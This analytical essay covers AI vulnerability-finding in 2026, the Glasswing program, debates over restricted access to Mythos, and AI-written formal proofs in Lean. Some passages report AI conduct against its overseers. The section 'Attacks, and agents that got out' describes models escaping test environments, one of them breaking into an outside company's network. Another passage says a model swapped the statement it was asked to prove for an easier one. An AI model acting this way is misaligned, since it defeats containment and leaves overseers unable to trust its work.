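VulnCheck, the program's sharpest critic, sees the same records as evidence of failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, although Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in that time. Cornelißen's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), attributes the gap between 217 and 629 to different definitions of a fix. The lower number covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the higher one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

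VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings comes from firms it hired to check them, and it includes real bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix. Curl is only one project, and probably a well-checked one, but a volunteer still has to spend hours on a report before learning that it is worthless.

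A released patch also has to reach the people who need it. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the versions people run. Finding such gaps used to be very hard and is now easy. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit. He says this leaves maintainers less time between disclosure and the first attack, and makes keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready less effective.

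This is worse for equipment than for browsers. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers fixed it, but device makers have to pass the fix on, and some devices will never get it. Anthropic's figures end at the release of a patch and don't track whether a hospital or a water plant has installed it, so they provide little information about the systems that worried Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in 2025.

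### Attacks, and agents that got out

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the figure would also be low if disclosure worked as intended and users installed the patches in time, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

Officials saw the same pattern more widely for most of the year. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that more than a thousand vulnerabilities had been patched in the Linux kernel in one month, still without a matching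 rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission. These statements are compatible because none of the weaknesses in the NCSC's cases were new. AI has so far helped attackers mostly by letting them search for old, neglected weaknesses faster and at lower cost. The agency thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It finds them easy to detect, but warns that later tools may be stealthier.

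States appear to use AI as well. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works for the military, cites a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic described as almost entirely AI-run. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous AI against several government bodies in another Asian country in August 2026. The British agency NCSC, in its annual review, *Cyber chief* (2026), expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed.

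Other cases involved no human attacker. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods. The most serious incident, in July, involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Booz Allen, a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, left its test environment and broke into an outside company's live network.

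AI safety writers have long worried about AIs that escape and spread. These models were taking security tests, so the incidents are weak evidence that any of them aimed to escape human control, but much better evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep a capable model inside a test. In most of the summer's cases the models used basic methods, which suggests that ordinary weaknesses are enough to let one out.

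### Who should have the bug-finder

Anthropic argues for restricted release because software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. It says that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough in May to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. If someone released such a model without them, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply. An attacker with the same model could immediately look for the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known patch in November. The NCSC found that attackers already use cheap open models, which suggests that criminals would also use a stronger one.

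Defenders' head start was shorter than they had hoped. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI announced at the end of April, about three weeks after Glasswing launched, that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview at the time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Cheaper models can already do some of this work. Mozilla found serious bugs with publicly available models before it had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic agrees that such models find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated.

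Three weeks would be enough for many of the patches that take two weeks on average, but not for a project with a queue of reports or a device that rarely gets updates. A rival's success in a test does not give criminals that ability, because companies can still filter customers' requests. The restriction probably gave defenders more than three weeks, but nobody has measured how much more.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That month the company also let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the next version. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that most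 of these customers receive the model's results but cannot use the model directly. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access with fewer filters.

A supporter of d/acc would object that in each of these steps, one company decides who counts as a defender. The first partners were mostly large American firms that could already afford good security. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion. The company can also lose control over access. That same month, the US government ordered the suspension of all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, under export controls, so anyone who depended on them for defense would have had to do without. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent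 body might eventually be a better home for work like this, which partly addresses Buterin's complaint about unaccountable control.

Some people would hide source code from AI bug-finders instead of restricting the model. Buterin rejected closed source as the solution in May 2026. Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners to use Mythos Preview on finished programs without their source code, so hiding the code offers limited protection. Closed source also makes progress harder to check. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone.

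The strongest argument for restriction applies while flaws are easy to find and slow to fix, and it weakens as patching speeds up. It also depends on the most neglected defenders getting help during that time. A volunteer who receives many unchecked reports gains much less from the head start than Mozilla did.

### The predictions of 2023 and 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI to strengthen attacks in six ways. The 2026 evidence supports three of them: more success at finding flaws, greater speed and larger scale. Cheap tools have probably also enabled less skilled people to carry out attacks. Stealth has not improved in the attacks the NCSC describes, and none of the incidents above involved AI-controlled weapons. The overview also describes a rogue AI that copies itself to other people's machines and survives there. That scenario remains untested, although the Hugging Face intrusion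 makes its first step look more realistic.

The backlog of unpatched flaws fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that better searching could help attackers first, but the low number of known exploits so far does not. Their assumption that searches are independent looks doubtful, because VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and thinks other people are finding the same bugs first. If so, the overlap helps developers who patch quickly, but attackers are likely to find the flaws that remain unpatched.

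Kokotajlo wanted several companies to stay within three months of the leader. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic were far closer than that on AISI's tests, which favors Buterin's picture of many capable actors over a single dominant one. Kokotajlo's other condition, that at least one of those companies has a trustworthy AI, looks harder to meet after the summer's escapes.

Buterin's prediction that developers would check every change before release is starting to come true at Mozilla, which plans to scan new code as its programmers submit it. But his claim about the endgame concerns software with almost no dangerous flaws left, and neither Firefox nor any project on Anthropic's dashboard has reached that point. The AI safety writers' worst fear, an AI-run attack that disables power or water for millions of people, also remains untested.

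## Since May 2026: Buterin's case for proving software correct

Buterin thinks developers can reach that endgame by proving that their most important software does what it should. He argued this in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, published on May 18, 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He considers AI that finds flaws a severe but transitional challenge, and expects defenders to end up better off than they were before it.

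Buterin was answering people who think defenders' only option is to outspend attackers on AI, or who want to abandon open source. If they were right, he argues, security would have to come from very large organizations and from hunting attackers around the world. He doesn't expect any one technique to prevent this, but he had pointed to a decline in software flaws in 2025 and thinks AI-written proofs will speed it up. His evidence this time is a chart of known vulnerabilities, which leaves out hidden ones like those that stayed in Firefox until Mythos Preview found them.

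### From a specification to a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a proof that a computer checks, that a program has a stated property. With AI it takes four steps:

1. People write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do.
2. An AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.
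4. People read the statement that Lean accepted and make sure it is the one they wanted. They don't have to read the program or the proof.

Suppose a program has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. A slow, readable version starts at 0 and adds each number in turn. A fast version computes n × (n + 1) / 2. Tests could compare the two for a few thousand values of n, but a proof can cover all of them. Both versions give 0 when n is 0. If they agree at some n, the slow version gets its next answer by adding n + 1:

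n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

The right-hand side is what the fast version gives for n + 1, so the two versions agree there too. Repeating the step shows that they agree for every whole number. Users can now run the fast version and read only the slow one.

This proof is about whole numbers of any size, but many programs store a number in 64 binary digits and drop whatever doesn't fit. The multiplication first goes over that limit when n is 4,294,967,296. The fast program then returns about 2.1 billion, when the right answer is about 9.2 quintillion. The proof is still valid, but its specification leaves out the 64-bit limit of the machine that runs the program. Lean would have rejected the proof if the specification had been about 64-bit numbers.

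### Why AI changes the cost

Computers have been able to check proofs for nearly sixty years, but few programmers used them for this because even obvious steps must be spelled out. In *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, CC (2026) describes spending two to three painful weeks on a one-page proof about voting systems. The original proof's remark that a result "can be easily extended" took 30 lines of code with 16 separate cases.

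AI suits this work because the checker catches its mistakes. Buterin suggests letting a model run for hours without supervision, since usually the worst that happens is that it makes no progress. But a model called Leanstral once swapped the statement he had asked it to prove for an easier one, so someone has to read the final statement.

Yoichi Hirai, who works on verification for Ethereum, had known for about ten years of a method for proving the correctness of programs in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor follows. He had never tried it because writing the proofs by hand would have taken too long. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he describes AI agents making 200 to 600 changes a day to such a project, which he often approved from his phone. One of the project's programs adds two 256-bit numbers, a and b, on a 64-bit processor by splitting each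 into four pieces and carrying from one piece to the next. The program takes 30 instructions, but the main part of its specification is only that a + b replaces b.

Buterin recommends proving software correct when the goal is much simpler than the program. His best example is a STARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The software is very complex, but its main security property can be stated in one sentence: if it accepts that program P turns input x into output y, then either P(x) = y or someone has broken the underlying hash function. A correctness proof can also cover a whole system, which helps with flaws in how two parts interact when each works on its own.

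### A small secure core

Buterin does not expect developers to prove all software correct. As in 2025, he accepts that they will still write much of it carelessly where security isn't critical. He predicts that software will keep splitting into a secure core and less reliable programs that run in sandboxes around it. The core manages these programs, so a failure in the core exposes everything, including people's money and personal data. He wants developers to keep the core small and use AI to make it safer.

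His candidates for such cores are all or part of an operating system's kernel, Ethereum, systems that run internet-connected devices and, he hopes, the hardware for work that doesn't need much speed. The connected devices matter because a sandbox alone would not stop the thermostat attack on a power grid. A thermostat needs permission to switch the heating, and an attacker needs only that permission. The core would therefore have to include the code that decides who may send the thermostat commands.

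### How far the projects have got

The clearest success so far is lean-zip, a new version of the common compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it between February and April 2026 in about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to CC. The main theorem in lean-zip is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns exactly the original. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that the AI converted an existing C library and that the result passed the library's tests. This is evidence that AI can rewrite old software as well as write new programs.

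Hirai's project, evm-asm, is more ambitious and less finished. It aims to produce a verified version of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which executes Ethereum's transactions. By June its developers had specified and proved 110 of the machine's instructions, according to the summary of a developers' call, *L1-zkEVM breakout #05, June 10, 2026*. But in late November the project's description, *evm.asm*, still warned against using it for anything of value. The code that reads and checks a block of transactions had tests but no proofs. The developers were also reconsidering the whole approach because Pancake, a verified compiler, looked promising, so the final system may not use their code.

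The evm-asm documentation is inconsistent about whether anyone has validated the processor's rules against the official specification. It opens with a warning that nobody has, but a later part describes proofs that connect the rules to an official model. The team has only its own version of the specification for the block-checking code, and is looking for one from outside because checking its work against its own version would be circular.

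ArkLib covers the mathematics behind STARKs and similar systems. Verified-zkEVM's *ArkLib* lists a range of protocols with theorems about their security, but in November the developers were still replacing the library's original foundation. Theorems proved on the old foundation do not automatically hold on the new one, so the developers have to move protocols across one at a time. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, many of the programs that use these protocols are written in Rust rather than Lean, so someone still has to prove that the Rust code follows the protocol.

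Some companies describe more complete results. zkSecurity reports that Intrinsic says it has verified OpenVM, a zero-knowledge proof system already in production, from end to end. A similar announcement about SP1 described a proof of its entire core, but participants in the June call heard that SP1 still had problems following the processor's specification. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a compiler that took over 1,700 hours of AI work, costing about $150,000. Paradigm says the compiler is not ready for real use and that people could probably exploit subtle gaps in the verification.

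AI safety advocates are helping with this work. Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with Signal and the Lean team to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code. Lean (2026) calls the project a "public moonshot".

### Where verified software still fails

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip that helps show what a proof covers. The blogger removed the theorems so that a Claude agent would not realize the code was verified and give up. The agent then ran the code more than 105 million times on inputs meant to make it fail, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

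It did find two flaws outside the verified code. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file with a false size in its header could crash it. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on while it runs and which the proofs had assumed worked. A very large size could wrap around to a small number, as in the multiplication above, so that a program reserved about 23 bytes of memory and then wrote far more than that.

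Cryspen's cryptographic libraries had more serious problems. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) presented thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had missed, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in Signal. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* places the other four in code that Cryspen had verified.

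Cryspen replies in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has verified only part of its code and that it documents which parts. It also wrote in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. By April, Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, had counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects. Its paper *The Verification Facade* (2026) traces them to wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound assumptions as well as unverified code. Careful documentation is a fair defense against the charge of hiding the gaps, but it does little for users who see the word "verified" and don't check the documentation.

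Buterin discusses the Cryspen bugs in his essay and thanks Kobeissi for reviewing it. He also describes a flaw researchers found in CompCert, a verified compiler, in 2011. CompCert's specification set no limit on a number that had to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler could produce instructions that didn't work. A proof can even lead designers to introduce a weakness. In 1979 Michael Rabin designed an encryption method with a proof that anyone who could read its messages could also factor a large number, which mathematicians believe is hard. But an attacker who tricked the key's owner into decrypting chosen messages could use the same reasoning to factor the number and recover the key.

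Other attacks bypass the program's logic. Someone nearby can measure a device's electrical signals as it encrypts, and after hundreds of thousands of encryptions may be able to work out the key. Researchers prove resistance to such attacks, but only for a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure. One common model limits how many places in a circuit the attacker can observe, but leaves out signals that depend on how a value changes from one moment to the next.

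### What the attack on HAWK implies

Proofs about encryption usually also assume that some mathematical problem is hard. Buterin's example is a theorem that anyone who could learn a Signal session key by eavesdropping on the key exchange could also solve a well-known problem. If an AI found a fast way to solve that problem, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer show that the key is safe from eavesdroppers.

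In July 2026 an AI, Mythos Preview, found an unexpected weakness of this kind in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let people check who sent a message. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. To break it, an attacker has to recover a hidden relationship between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

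The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For a small version meant as a test for attackers, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38 steps. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack recovers a key for this version in under four hours on one large server. The two versions intended for real use remain impractical to break, at an estimated 2^108 and 2^182 operations, down from 2^150 and 2^288. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, because doubling its parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

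No deployed system used HAWK, and the attack does not carry over to the other candidates or to lattice cryptography in general. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, but the attack is still far from practical and does not break the full cipher. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately make them messy. It expresses less confidence in public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures, because such systems depend on a few neatly structured problems that too few people have studied. The HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

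The timing supports Buterin's idea of a difficult transition, since the flaw was found before anyone relied on HAWK and while much of the world is moving to new schemes. A flaw in encryption already in use would be harder to repair, because every device would need the replacement and attackers could still read old messages they had recorded. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have received too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that AI will soon find.

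### Old systems, deceived people and stronger AIs

The safety writers' concern about old infrastructure applies to proofs as much as to patches, because a water plant that cannot stop to install an update cannot easily stop to replace its software either. Buterin's essay does not discuss such plants, but he would probably reply that only the core needs proving, that AI is making rewrites cheap, and that the liability he proposed in 2025 would give owners a reason to pay for them. The conversion of zlib supports the point about cost. But zlib is a compression library with a clear specification and a ready set of tests, and a plant's decades-old control software may have neither.

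Attackers can also deceive people without using any software flaw. Yudkowsky's question in 2025 about chatbots and psychosis raised a related worry. Buterin's 2025 exception for complicated human intentions applies to proofs too, since a verified wallet will still send money to a thief if its owner approves the payment. His earlier proposals would partly help, because limited permissions reduce what one deceived person can give away, and requiring approval from several people forces the attacker to fool more than one of them. An AI that could persuade most people would still get past these protections.

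Buterin accepts that Lean may have bugs, which partly concedes Ruthenis's 2025 objection that a superintelligence could defeat the proof check. He recommends describing the same intention in several ways and having a computer check that the descriptions agree. For example, ten friends could each list the properties a program should have. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (2026), Hirai suggests using programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that more people can compare the definitions with what they know.

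These methods help most when the checks are independent. A second proof checker written by a different team could catch a false proof that the first one accepted, but it would not catch an omission in the specification. Buterin admits that ten provably equivalent versions of Ethereum's virtual machine could all contain the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions. CC asks who audits the AI if the same AI writes both the specification and the proof. Formal verification lets people use a proof from an AI they distrust, which partly answers Demski's worry about untrustworthy builders. But they still have to understand the statement that was proved, and Buterin describes one of his own statements as barely readable.
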